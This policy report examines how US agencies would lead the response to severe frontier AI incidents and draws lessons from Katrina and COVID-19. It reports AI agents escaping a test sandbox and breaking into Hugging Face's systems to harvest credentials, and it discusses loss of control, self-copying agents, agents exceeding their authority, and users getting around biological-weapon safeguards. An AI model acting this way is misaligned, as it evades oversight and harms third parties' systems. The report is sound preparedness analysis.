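# Designing government crisis response for a severe frontier AI incident

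## What is a severe frontier AI incident, and how do governments normally handle a crisis?

A severe frontier AI incident is an event involving one of the most capable AI models that threatens mass harm or national security and that the model's developer cannot handle alone. Governments already have written plans, committees, legal powers and on-call staff for other emergencies, such as hurricanes, epidemics and cyberattacks. They developed these arrangements for dangers that officials had already experienced. It is unclear how much of this preparation would carry over to an AI incident.

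### Models, weights and agents

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose AI" to mean models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing text or producing images. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so which models count as frontier changes as the technology improves. Most companies that build frontier models are American.

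A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers called model weights. Producing the weights takes enormous computing power, but they are stored as files, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet, which lets them monitor how customers use the model and cut off a customer's access. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, and they cannot withdraw these open-weight models afterwards.

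An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions on computers. A person gives it a goal, and the agent runs commands, visits websites and writes code with little or no step-by-step direction. One operator can run many agents at once.

### Four kinds of incident

In a weight theft, an intruder or a disloyal employee copies model weights that the developer meant to keep private. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which an American developer decides to delay the release of a powerful new model for some months while it works on safeguards. Before the release, a foreign state obtains the weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses the model to develop stronger ones.

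Two public cases from 2026 show different ways outsiders can exploit a developer's model. In September, US officials accused Chinese companies of copying American models by distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers without ever holding the original weights (Rozen and Vicens, 2026, *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology*). In April, an unauthorised group reportedly got access to Mythos, a model that the American developer Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release, by guessing its location (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). A developer can lock out people who are using a model on its servers, but it can't do this to a thief who has a copy of the model.

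AI agents may also act outside anyone's control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The term is most useful when regaining control is hard or impossible.

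A milder incident occurred in July 2026 at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intruder that was a system of AI agents. It got in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread through several internal clusters of computers over a weekend. Hugging Face did not know which model was behind it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that, five days after the disclosure, the AI developer OpenAI identified the models as its own, one of them unreleased. They had been taking a test of hacking ability, for which OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards, and had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed environment for testing, to look for the solution. Hugging Face closed the hole, removed the intruder and found no tampering with its public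 models. The incident probably falls short of "severe" because the two companies managed it with some hired specialists, but the agents had broken into another company's systems without any person telling them to.

In an AI-assisted cyberattack, people choose the target and AI makes them faster or more skilful. Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies indicating that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in this way. Examples of an attack on a national scale are still fictional. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one that RAND, an American research institute, wrote for its crisis exercises. In this scenario, someone attacks vehicles, drones, and the controls of water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. The players do not know at first whether a state, a terrorist group or an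 uncontrolled AI agent is responsible. Until they know the cause, the event could be either an AI-assisted attack by people or a loss of control over an AI system.

In a biological attack carried out with AI's help, a model would have given the attackers knowledge or designs that they could not have managed without. In another scenario by Wasil and colleagues, a company adds safeguards against questions about biological weapons to a model and publishes its weights, and users find a way around the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues write that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build biological weapons. These test results are not evidence that anyone has built such a weapon with AI's help.

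### The ordinary sequence of a crisis response

Emergency managers in most countries work through roughly the same steps, though in practice the steps overlap and officials go back to earlier ones. The response to a hurricane approaching the American Gulf coast illustrates the steps in order.

Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center use data from satellites, buoys and aircraft, and usually detect the storm days before it reaches land. The centre then sends bulletins on a fixed timetable to state and local emergency managers and to broadcasters. It aims to issue a hurricane watch about 48 hours before strong winds could arrive, and a warning about 36 hours before it expects them.

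Escalation means moving the response to a higher level, and it works best when officials have agreed the conditions beforehand. For example, a county may staff its emergency operations centre around the clock once a storm forecast meets a set threshold. If the storm looks likely to overwhelm the state, the governor asks the president for a federal declaration, which makes federal money and other help available. The next step is convening, in which representatives of the police, hospitals, transport departments, power companies and the National Guard meet in person or on a call and share the same information about the storm.

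Someone then has to lead the response. For a hurricane, the choice is nearly automatic, because state and local officials direct the response on the ground and the Federal Emergency Management Agency coordinates federal aid. A lead agency coordinates the work of the other agencies, which keep their own powers. It often does this through a temporary group, and it settles who does what when two agencies claim a task or none does.

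The hardest decision before a storm is usually whether and when to order an evacuation. Officials must decide using a forecast with a known margin of error. If they order an evacuation and the storm turns away, it costs a lot of money and some residents will ignore the next order. If they give the order too late, families will be stuck in traffic as the water rises.

Action is the visible part of the response. Officials send buses and rescue boats, open shelters, and park generators just outside the storm's path. They also keep the public informed from the first bulletin to the last. The mayor, the governor and the forecasters need to give residents the same instructions and tell them what nobody knows yet. Recovery starts when the wind drops and can last for years, as crews restore power and families wait for repairs and grants. During those years, investigators review what went wrong and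 planners rewrite the plan.

### One plan for every danger, or one for each

Many governments keep one all-hazards plan, rather than a separate plan for each kind of emergency, and attach annexes for specific hazards. The base plan covers what nearly every emergency needs: who may activate the operations centre, how agencies ask each other for help, who speaks to the public, and who pays. Each annex adds what only that hazard requires. A hurricane annex has evacuation zones and a timetable counted back from the arrival of the winds, while a nuclear accident annex has limits on the radiation dose a rescue worker may receive.

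The advantage of the common structure is that officials use it in every flood and ice storm, so they already know it when they face an emergency nobody planned for. Its weakness is that a general plan can provide a meeting room, a chairperson and a telephone list without the information officials need about the specific danger.

Governments could handle AI incidents under existing annexes or write a new one. Existing annexes would cover much of the work, because a cyberattack carried out with AI's help is still a cyberattack, and an epidemic fills hospitals regardless of who designed the pathogen. But no existing annex clearly covers AI agents that nobody controls. Wasil and colleagues argued for formal plans for specific AI scenarios, with triggers that would activate them. They pointed out that AI-related risk did not appear in the National Preparedness Report, the US government's account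 of how ready the country is for disasters. However, an AI annex would need constant updating, since the technology changes within months. And if the cyber and AI annexes named different leads, the response to an incident that fit both would begin with an argument about who is in charge.

### What reviews and rehearsals can prove

An after-action report is a written review of what worked and what failed in a real emergency or an exercise. The two kinds of report carry different weight as evidence. After a real storm, reviewers have call logs, emails and witnesses, and can establish, say, that a request for buses went unanswered for a day. This is strong evidence that such a failure can happen, but weaker evidence about how to fix it. The reviewers know the outcome, which makes warnings look clearer than they were. The agency under review may be writing the report. And nobody can rerun the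 storm with a better plan to see whether it would have helped.

A tabletop exercise is a rehearsal in which officials talk through their decisions in an invented scenario without carrying them out. In the RAND sessions, which follow a typical format, ten to sixteen people play senior national security officials for two hours, without preparation, while a facilitator plays the president's National Security Advisor. The situation changes once, between the first and second rounds. Notetakers record which facts the players ask for and which tools they wish they had.

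Tabletop exercises like these are good for finding gaps. If a room of experienced officials cannot say who could order a data centre offline, then either nobody has that power or the people who would need it do not know who holds it. But an exercise cannot show that a plan would work, because whoever writes the scenario decides what happens next. RAND's players learn the cause of the attack from the script in the second round, a week later in game time, while a real government might wait months to find out.

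The small number of sessions also limits what can be concluded from these exercises. The RAND report covers four sessions with 50 participants, of whom 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere and 17 were current or former officials, and the organisers made small changes to the scenario along the way. Smith and colleagues leave judgments about the best policy until they have many more runs to compare. Full-scale exercises, in which staff use the real telephones, vehicles and networks, test more than discussion can, but they cost far more, so governments hold fewer of them.

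AI companies also make their own preparations, and by October 2026 they were working on "day after" scenarios for a public revolt (Curi, 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*). Governments learn only what the companies choose to share about this planning.

### Where an AI incident might strain the machinery

The steps above are easier to follow in a hurricane, because forecasters see it coming, everyone agrees what it is, and it ends. Five features of AI incidents could make these steps harder. Emergency managers have dealt with each feature before in some form. In 2010, for example, the US government relied on the oil company BP's equipment and engineers to stop the Deepwater Horizon leak, and epidemics have always crossed borders. It is much less clear how well the crisis response system would cope with several of these features at once.

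The government owns the satellites that find hurricanes, but in an AI incident private companies hold much of the evidence and most of the controls. In July 2026 Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events and had reported the break-in to law enforcement, but it could not identify the model responsible. OpenAI could. The commercial models that Hugging Face's investigators tried first blocked their requests, because the safety filters could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out, and the team had to switch to an open-weight model on its own machines. It is unclear whether a government could detect an incident that the developer had missed or kept quiet about, or stop a model without the developer's engineers.

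Another difficulty is that software can be copied. Wasil and colleagues write that weights cannot be "unreleased" once they have spread, and they conclude that most of the preparation for theft should go into preventing it. A group coordinating a flood response can disband after the water drains away, but it is unclear what containment would mean for a file that may exist in any number of places, or when the emergency would be over.

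Time is another difficulty. A 36-hour warning gives officials time to meet, hear objections and decide, but the agents at Hugging Face took tens of thousands of actions over a single weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day, but ministers and their advisers cannot assemble that fast. Somani and colleagues also found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It remains an open question which decisions officials could take in advance and which they could safely leave to a duty officer or a company.

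Officials may also have to act without knowing the cause. They can evacuate people from a hurricane without knowing why it formed, but players in the RAND exercises wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue agent. Are there measures that make sense whoever is responsible, and would they be enough to contain the situation until investigators identified the cause?

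Finally, the harm may cross borders from the start. A model built in one country can run on rented servers in a second and disable a hospital in a third. Hurricanes also strike several countries, but each government can respond on its own coast. If AI agents were copying themselves between data centres, a shutdown in one country would achieve little while others left their machines running. It is unclear who would lead the response, or whether rival governments would share evidence about models they regard as strategic secrets.

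## Which US agency would be in charge?

No single agency would be in charge of the response to a severe AI incident in the United States. Federal plans assign responsibility by the kind of harm, with different agencies leading on computer network intrusions, on blackouts and evacuations, and on disease. An AI incident could trigger several of these plans at once, and none of them makes any agency responsible for dealing with the AI model itself.

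### Cyber incidents

President Obama's *Presidential Policy Directive* (2016), usually called PPD-41, set the rules for cyber incidents. It defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that jeopardises computers, data or the infrastructure that computers control. An incident is "significant" if it is likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety, and neither definition requires a human attacker.

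For significant incidents, the directive splits the federal response into three concurrent jobs. The FBI, acting for the Justice Department, leads threat response, which means investigating the incident, identifying those responsible and trying to disrupt them. The Department of Homeland Security, now through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), leads asset response. It gives the victim technical help and searches for other organisations with the same weakness. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support by bringing together what the intelligence agencies know. A company that is attacked manages its own business recovery, usually without government involvement.

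A temporary body called a Cyber Unified Coordination Group brings the lead agencies together. The department responsible for the affected industry also joins, so the Energy Department would take part after an attack on a power company. A group can be formed when senior White House committees order it or two agencies request it. The government must form one if an incident affects infrastructure whose failure could be catastrophic for a region or the country.

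This group has no commander. Agencies keep control of their own staff and equipment unless their heads agree otherwise. *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (Obama, 2016) assigns disputes that members cannot settle to the Cyber Response Group, a White House committee of senior officials from about a dozen departments and agencies. The committee resolves these disputes and sends options further up when it needs higher-level guidance. This arrangement preserves each agency's legal powers, but it can be slow. Arguments over who was in charge delayed federal help after Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

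CISA's draft *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024) specifies who makes each main decision. The agencies on the Cyber Response Group rate an incident's severity by consensus, and the National Security Council decides if they disagree. An incident at level three or above on the severity scale counts as significant. The coordination group sets shared priorities, and the lead agencies decide together when the response can end. The plan is voluntary for companies and covers only the cyber part of an incident. Other plans cover help for people affected by the physical consequences, such as residents of a city that loses heat after a cyberattack.

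### Blackouts, disasters and disease

The main plan for physical consequences is the National Response Framework, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) publishes. It groups federal help into functions such as transport, medical care and energy, each with a coordinating department. A presidential directive from 2003 makes the Secretary of Homeland Security the principal federal official for managing domestic incidents.

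Much of the money comes through the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law. The act defines a major disaster as a natural catastrophe, or a fire, flood or explosion from any cause, so a blackout that began with software might not qualify. A long winter blackout would fit more easily under the act's definition of an emergency, which is any occasion when the president decides that states need federal help to save lives, protect property or avert a catastrophe. A governor usually has to request either declaration. Once it is made, FEMA can deliver generators before anyone knows why the power failed, but the declaration does not settle who should deal with the cause.

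For epidemics and biological attacks, planners use the Biological Incident Annex to the federal response plans. The Department of Health and Human Services leads the public health and medical response. The FBI leads the criminal investigation if someone may have released the pathogen on purpose, and the Agriculture Department leads on diseases of crops and livestock. These roles would stay the same if the attackers had used an AI model. Investigators would want the developer's records of who asked the model what, but they could request them as part of an ordinary criminal inquiry. A biological attack therefore has some of the clearest lead agencies of the four kinds of incident in this report.

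The Principals Committee of the National Security Council sits above all these plans. Its members are the heads of the main national security departments, and the National Security Advisor normally chairs it. RAND's exercises put their players in roughly the committee's position. The committee can set policy, settle disputes between departments and present options to the president. It is poorly suited to managing an incident hour by hour, because its members have departments to run and few of them know how a power grid or an AI model works.

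### Which plans still apply

Presidential directives normally stay in force until a president replaces or revokes them, and CISA was still treating PPD-41 as the basis for its planning in 2025. CISA took public comments on a revision of the 2016 cyber plan until 14 February 2025. The revision was still a draft later that year, according to CISA's web page *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*. CISA does not appear to have published a final version since, which leaves the 2016 plan as the most recent finished one.

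The broader disaster plans are also unsettled. In March 2025 President Trump ordered a review of national preparedness policies, with instructions to move away from the all-hazards approach. The National Response Framework is built on that approach, so it is uncertain how much of the Framework will last.

PPD-41 does not mention AI, and neither does the main text of the 2024 draft. The Stafford Act and the 2019 edition of the National Response Framework are both older than today's frontier models. Officials could still start work under the existing plans, because the definitions are broad enough to cover most of what an AI system could do to a computer network or a power grid. They would run into trouble with tasks that nobody foresaw in 2016.

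### Example: an AI agent disrupts a power grid

Suppose an AI agent built on an American developer's model is running on servers rented from a cloud company. In January it enters the control network of a regional grid operator and switches off power to two million people. At first nobody knows that an AI agent is involved. The table lists the facts in the order officials might learn them.

| What officials learn | Plan that applies | Who could claim the lead | What no plan assigns |
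|---|---|---|---|
| Two states have lost power in freezing weather | National Response Framework, and the Stafford Act if the governors ask for help | FEMA for federal aid, the Energy Department for help with restoring power | Very little, since storms have made these roles familiar |
| An intruder changed settings in the operator's control network | PPD-41 and the National Cyber Incident Response Plan | CISA for technical help, the FBI for the investigation | A final say when CISA wants to wipe machines that the FBI wants as evidence |
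| The intruder is an AI agent on rented servers | PPD-41 | The FBI, because the servers hold evidence, or CISA, because the agent may attack others from there | The job of finding every other copy of the agent |
| The agent uses an American developer's model | No plan clearly applies | CISA, the FBI or the Commerce Department | The job of working with the developer, and the decision whether other customers may keep using the model |
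| No person seems to have ordered the attack | PPD-41, because its definition covers any such event | The FBI, although it has no suspect | The judgement that the agent is back under control |

The blackout is the easiest part to assign. Under Obama's annex, the cyber group has to form a combined group with whoever is managing the physical effects. FEMA, the Energy Department, CISA, the FBI and the intelligence director's office would therefore work together. They would share information about the outage and have a well-rehearsed way of sending generators to hospitals.

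The developer fits less neatly into PPD-41, which treats companies mainly as victims that need help or as partners that can provide it. In this example, nobody has broken into the developer, and its own model is the intruder. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, may know the model better than any other agency does. Commerce has a seat on the Cyber Response Group, but neither the directive nor the main text of the draft plan gives CAISI a role. Someone would probably think to call CAISI, but three agencies might call the developer separately and ask for different things, or each might assume another had called.

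The FBI is also an awkward fit for its role. The White House gave it the lead on threat response because significant cyber incidents often involve "at least the possibility of a nation-state actor". The bureau is good at finding people and building cases against them. But if the AI agent acted without instructions, the urgent task would be to find and stop every running copy, which is closer to fixing a fault than to catching a criminal. The lead agencies could probably improvise a division of labour within a day or two, but a fast-moving AI agent might not leave them that much time.

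The grid operator might also have installed the agent itself. Many US utilities already use AI tools to warn staff of equipment problems. Cilluffo and Sellers, who work on infrastructure security at Auburn University's McCrary Institute, warn in *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission* (2026) that agents able to change equipment settings could fail, exceed their authority or fall under an attacker's influence. In that case, the first sign of trouble would look like a software fault, and the operator's engineers might spend hours on it before anyone thought to call CISA or the FBI.

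### What the AI Action Plan asked for

The Trump administration recognized part of this problem in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called on the government to build AI into "existing incident response doctrine" instead of creating a separate system (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Management*, 2026). Under the plan, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, was to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries to include AI in standards, response frameworks and the "fly-away kits" that response teams take to the scene of an incident.

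CISA's task was to update the playbooks that federal agencies follow after a cyber incident. According to the R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America’s AI Action Plan*, agencies' security chiefs would have to coordinate with their chief AI officers, privacy officials and CAISI. These are sensible improvements to how incident teams work, but they do not settle who would lead those teams when several departments have a claim to do so.

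Progress has been slow. Ten months after the plan came out, Raunak, from NIST's information technology laboratory, and Cihon, from CAISI, outlined the problem at a NIST workshop and were still asking whether existing guidance was sufficient. They proposed to divide incidents into attacks on AI systems, such as model theft, and harm from the misuse or malfunction of AI, such as help with making a biological weapon. NIST and CAISI planned to work on each separately.

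Their working definition of an attack on AI came from a playbook that CISA (2025) released in January 2025, six months before the Action Plan. That playbook covers voluntary sharing of information about AI security incidents. NIST's partial list of existing guides for the workshop included work from Japan's AI safety institute and Carnegie Mellon University, but no revised response playbook from CISA.

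The Hugging Face break-in, two months after the workshop, shows why the proposed division may be hard to apply. It was both an intrusion into a company's network and a malfunction of OpenAI's models, so it would fall under both streams of work. If each category had separate guidance, responders would need to know the cause before they could choose which guidance to follow.

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI security, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, it asks developers to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before they share them with other trusted partners. It also sets up a clearinghouse for information about AI-related vulnerabilities and threats. The order assigns the work on deploying frontier models securely jointly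 to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA, in consultation with several White House officials. Early access could help officials understand a model that later causes an incident, but the order spread responsibility for frontier models across still more agencies.

### The changes of autumn 2026

On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred name for AI. Its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups, Geller reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The announcement did not mention CISA, which already works with infrastructure operators every day.

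The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to produce answers. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force had asked the president's council of science advisers to assess AI risk in cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. These topics match the incidents that worry emergency planners quite well. At a meeting on 12 November, the members discussed AI-powered cyberattacks and how to get infrastructure operators to report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (The Express Tribune, 2026). Better reporting would help whichever agency took the lead.

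A week later Sean Cairncross, the president's top cybersecurity official, lost his job. He had been national cyber director, the head of a White House office that coordinates cyber policy, since August 2025. Geller (2026) wrote in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* that Cairncross had fallen out of favour after clashing with other officials over AI security. Clayton took over as acting director. Trump has chosen Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, for the permanent post, but she needs the Senate's approval.

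Clayton now has three jobs that would matter in an AI incident. Under PPD-41, the intelligence director's office leads one of the three lines of work, and the cyber director's office is supposed to help coordinate all of them. Having one person in both posts could get intelligence to the White House faster, but it could also require Clayton to settle disputes involving the intelligence director's own staff. In a crisis lasting several days, one person could not do all three jobs well.

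The agencies below are short-staffed. CISA lost many staff to layoffs and buyouts early in Trump's second term. In June 2026 it was preparing to hire hundreds of replacements (DiMolfetta, *CISA sees leadership shakeup after infrastructure security chief moves to ONCD*, 2026). By late November about 400 candidates were going through hiring or security clearance, and the agency planned to hire at least 600 more people (Sabin, *U.S. cyber leadership vacuum meets the AI era*, 2026). The national cyber director's office has also shrunk. CISA has only an acting director, Nick Andersen, and senators in both parties oppose Trump's nominee for the permanent job, Palantir security executive Mike LoSapio.

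CISA has continued to plan despite this. In October it published a four-year strategy that includes a review of whether its capabilities are adequate (Starks, *CISA publishes strategy with eye on the next four years*, 2026). In November its staff received guidance on what senior officials need to know about major risks and the agency's ability to respond (DiMolfetta, *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*, 2026). The agency is evidently preparing for large incidents, though it has no public role in the White House's plans for AI.

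### White House coordination or a standing agency

The administration justifies running AI security from the White House by the number of departments involved. A spokesperson told Sabin that the administration was taking a "whole-of-government approach", and a senior official said that Clayton's intelligence and AI work overlaps with cybersecurity. The White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) makes the same general case for coordination. The argument has some merit, because the grid example involves at least five departments and CISA cannot give orders to the FBI or the Energy Department. Only the president, or someone who clearly speaks for the president, can quickly end an argument between cabinet members.

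Critics reply that coordinating agencies is different from responding to an incident. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators if it left CISA out. CISA has security advisers around the country who know the operators in their regions, and it runs a standing partnership in which companies and agencies plan together. A new task force would need years to build similar relationships. Former officials also complained to Sabin about constant leadership turnover, and one argued that a recent wave of technology outages showed how poorly the administration communicates about cybersecurity.

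Most of these critics are anonymous, and some may be defending their old agency. CISA may also still be involved despite its absence from announcements, since the June order gave it several tasks. But the critics are right about the basic division of labour under PPD-41, in which the White House settles disputes and the agencies do the work. The task force, with its 120-day schedule and commissioned report, can advise on policy, but nothing public suggests that it has staff on call at night or teams that could travel to a power station. If it took over during a crisis, it would have to borrow those people from the agencies it had left out of its plans.

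Outside groups have proposed two ways of giving an agency the lead. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the Department of Homeland Security is well placed to lead preparations for AI emergencies, including loss of control, because it has experience with disasters and links to every infrastructure sector. CSET also says the department would need more AI expertise, which is a serious condition given how many people CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, has lost.

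In August 2026, the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that the government designate AI as critical infrastructure and put CISA in charge of the new sector's cybersecurity. Critical infrastructure is the official category for systems the country depends on, such as power, water and banking. Johnson (2026) reports in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that the sector would include frontier models, their weights, data centres and chips. CISA already manages eight of the 16 existing sectors. Designation gives companies access to federal threat intelligence, security software and help with incidents, often for free.

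The proposal would partly close the gap in the grid example. Under PPD-41, the agency responsible for a sector joins the coordination group whenever an incident affects that sector. If AI were a sector, CISA would have a standing relationship with the developer and a clear reason to make the call. The designation would be most useful after a theft of model weights, when the developer is the victim. It would help less if an AI agent attacked somebody else, because its main purpose is to protect AI companies from attack. The government would still have to decide who judges whether a model is safe to keep running.

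It would also have to get the other departments to agree. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, told Johnson that any attempt to name a federal lead for AI security would start a turf war. Cilluffo and Sellers think the choice of organisation matters less than whether it has clear objectives, authority and accountability. They are probably right that a new title alone would achieve little. But someone specific has to hold the authority, and the grid operator's engineers would need to know before a blackout whom to call.

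## What have past emergencies shown about divided responsibility?

Official reviews of disasters often conclude that nobody knew who was in charge. That complaint covers three different failures. The first is that nobody has named a lead, or each agency believes another one has the job. The second is that everyone knows who the lead is, but it cannot give other agencies orders, pay them or supply enough staff. The third is that the lead has enough authority and staff, but somebody else has the information it needs. A president can quickly name a lead, but that will not produce trained staff or reveal a break-in that a company has not noticed.

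### When nobody has clearly taken charge

Hurricane Katrina reached the Gulf coast on Monday 29 August 2005, broke the levees and flooded about 80 per cent of New Orleans. A national plan less than a year old made the Secretary of Homeland Security, Michael Chertoff, responsible for managing the federal response. Under the plan, he was expected to declare an "incident of national significance" and name a senior official to coordinate the response on the ground. He did both on Tuesday. The House Select Bipartisan Committee concluded in *A Failure of Initiative* (2006) that he should have done so by Saturday, two days before landfall.

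Meanwhile, federal agencies generally waited for the states to ask for help, as they would in an ordinary storm. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that key officials had misunderstood their roles under the plan. PBS (2006) reported that this led to "multiple chains of command" and confusion about where to send requests. Military command was also split, because Louisiana's governor, Kathleen Blanco, refused a White House proposal to put National Guard and regular troops under one commander.

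The White House's own review, *The Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina* (2006), was gentler. It did not assign blame and included a 20-page section on what went right, according to WUTC's *White House Report* (2006). But two of the four critical flaws it listed in national preparedness were the unified management of the response and command and control within the federal government (quoted in Relias Media's *Katrina's lessons*). The House investigators and the White House had very different reasons for writing, so their agreement on this point is fairly strong evidence.

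A smaller case from early 2020 shows the same failure inside a single department. The government flew 808 Americans home from the Chinese province where COVID-19 began, and 329 more from a cruise ship in Japan. The State Department was in charge until the planes landed. After that, officials at the State Department and two agencies of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) believed HHS's emergency preparedness office was leading, but that office believed it was only helping.

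The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Historically Unprepared* (2022) describes how the preparedness office and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) then argued over whether passengers who had tested positive could fly with those who had not. The two groups ended up flying together. When the passengers reached military bases for quarantine, no federal order at first prevented them from leaving. HHS lawyers had classified the flights from China as an evacuation, not a "repatriation", which put the CDC in charge, but the CDC says nobody told it. HHS had never rehearsed bringing people home during a pandemic.

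### A lead without authority, money or staff

In August 2019, five months before the first confirmed American case of COVID-19, HHS ran a four-day exercise called Crimson Contagion. Staff from 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals rehearsed their response to a scenario in which a new influenza virus had spread from China. The exercise began 47 days after the scenario's first American case, when its forecasters expected 586,000 deaths in the United States.

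Senior officials had agreed before the exercise that HHS would lead, but this settled much less than they had hoped, according to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020). Some participants thought HHS led the whole response, while others thought it led only the medical part and FEMA handled everything else. A 2016 presidential directive allowed a department other than Homeland Security to lead the response to an unusual threat, but an older directive still named Homeland Security as the lead. The 2016 directive also gave the lead department no way to assign work to other agencies or pay for it, which FEMA can do after a hurricane.

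The confusion caused practical problems within four days. HHS and FEMA both sent the National Security Council briefings for senior leaders, and participants did not know which were official. The two agencies kept their information in different computer systems, which made it hard to keep a shared picture of the outbreak. FEMA asked HHS for guidance on problems outside medicine and often got no answer before the exercise ended, because answering required an influenza expert who also understood the effects on the rest of the economy. HHS estimated that it would need more than $10 billion immediately, but getting emergency money from Congress could take two months.

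HHS completed the report in January 2020, the same month the CDC confirmed the first American case of COVID-19. By then it was too late to rewrite the directives, and the federal response went through four leadership arrangements in about nine weeks.

| From | Who led the federal response | The situation at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 14 January 2020 | The National Security Council coordinated daily meetings of agencies | No confirmed case in the United States |
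| 29 January | The health secretary, as chair of a White House task force | The CDC had confirmed the first US case eight days earlier |
| 26 February | Vice President Pence, through the task force, with HHS still the lead agency on paper | The CDC confirmed its first case of possible community spread |
| 19 March | FEMA | The president had declared a national emergency six days earlier |

Some of the people affected learned of these changes from the news. Robert Kadlec, who ran the preparedness office and had overseen Crimson Contagion, read in a 2 March article that he would lead HHS's response. The White House then removed him from its task force meetings. A senior FEMA official described the agency's takeover as "reorganizing the government in two hours". FEMA had never led the response to an infectious disease, and no pandemic plan gave it that role.

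Kadlec told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that the exercise had already exposed the ambiguity about who was in charge and how little HHS could do by itself. Kadlec's office had about 800 people, compared with about 20,000 at FEMA. His regional offices had four to six staff each, while FEMA's had 150 to 200.

These numbers are the best evidence for the changes in leadership. Pete Gaynor, FEMA's administrator at the time, said the response would have failed if HHS had stayed in charge as originally planned. He may be right, but then the planners should have prepared the handover in advance. They had known about the problem for years, because a recommendation to clarify the roles of HHS and Homeland Security had been outstanding for more than a decade. After examining biological incident plans and after-action reports from 2009 to 2019, GAO recommended that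 departments do more to share their exercise priorities and monitor progress.

It is hard to say how much delay the confusion caused. The administration made no nationwide attempt to slow the virus until 55 days after the first confirmed case. In those weeks the CDC's test kits also failed, which a clearer chain of command would not have fixed, and senior officials were still trying to keep the virus out of the country. Democratic staff wrote the Senate report about a Republican administration, although they held more than 90 interviews and briefings and also criticised earlier administrations.

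Britain's lead government department model puts one ministry in charge of preparing for and responding to each kind of emergency. The Department of Health and Social Care was the lead for pandemics, yet Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, the first report of the official UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded that the country's system for civil emergencies had "failed their citizens" (quoted in Harper Macleod's *The UK Covid-19 Inquiry releases its Module 1 Report*). A pandemic also disrupts schools, trains and businesses, which a health ministry does not run. Michael Gove, a former Cabinet Office minister, told the inquiry that too much was asked of the health department early in the pandemic, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*.

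The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended abolishing the lead-department model for "whole-system" emergencies, which affect most of government at once. It recommended that the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of government, lead preparations instead, and that ministers cut the number of committees involved. In January 2025 the government accepted a central role for emergencies as large as a pandemic but kept lead departments for smaller ones, arguing that the ministry that deals with an issue every day understands it best (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The government says the Cabinet Office has since worked with other departments on plans that define who does what in particular whole-system emergencies.

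This is a reasonable compromise, but someone has to decide which kind of emergency has begun. A strange illness in one city or a fault at one data centre will look at first like a job for a single department. The handover to the centre of government could then come in the middle of the crisis, as it did in Washington in 2020.

### Information that the lead did not have

Katrina also shows how one part of a government can be slow to accept information from another. A FEMA official, Marty Bahamonde, saw a large levee breach from a helicopter on Monday evening and reported it, but the White House did not treat the breach as confirmed until Tuesday morning. The House investigators criticised the White House for discounting reports that turned out to be accurate.

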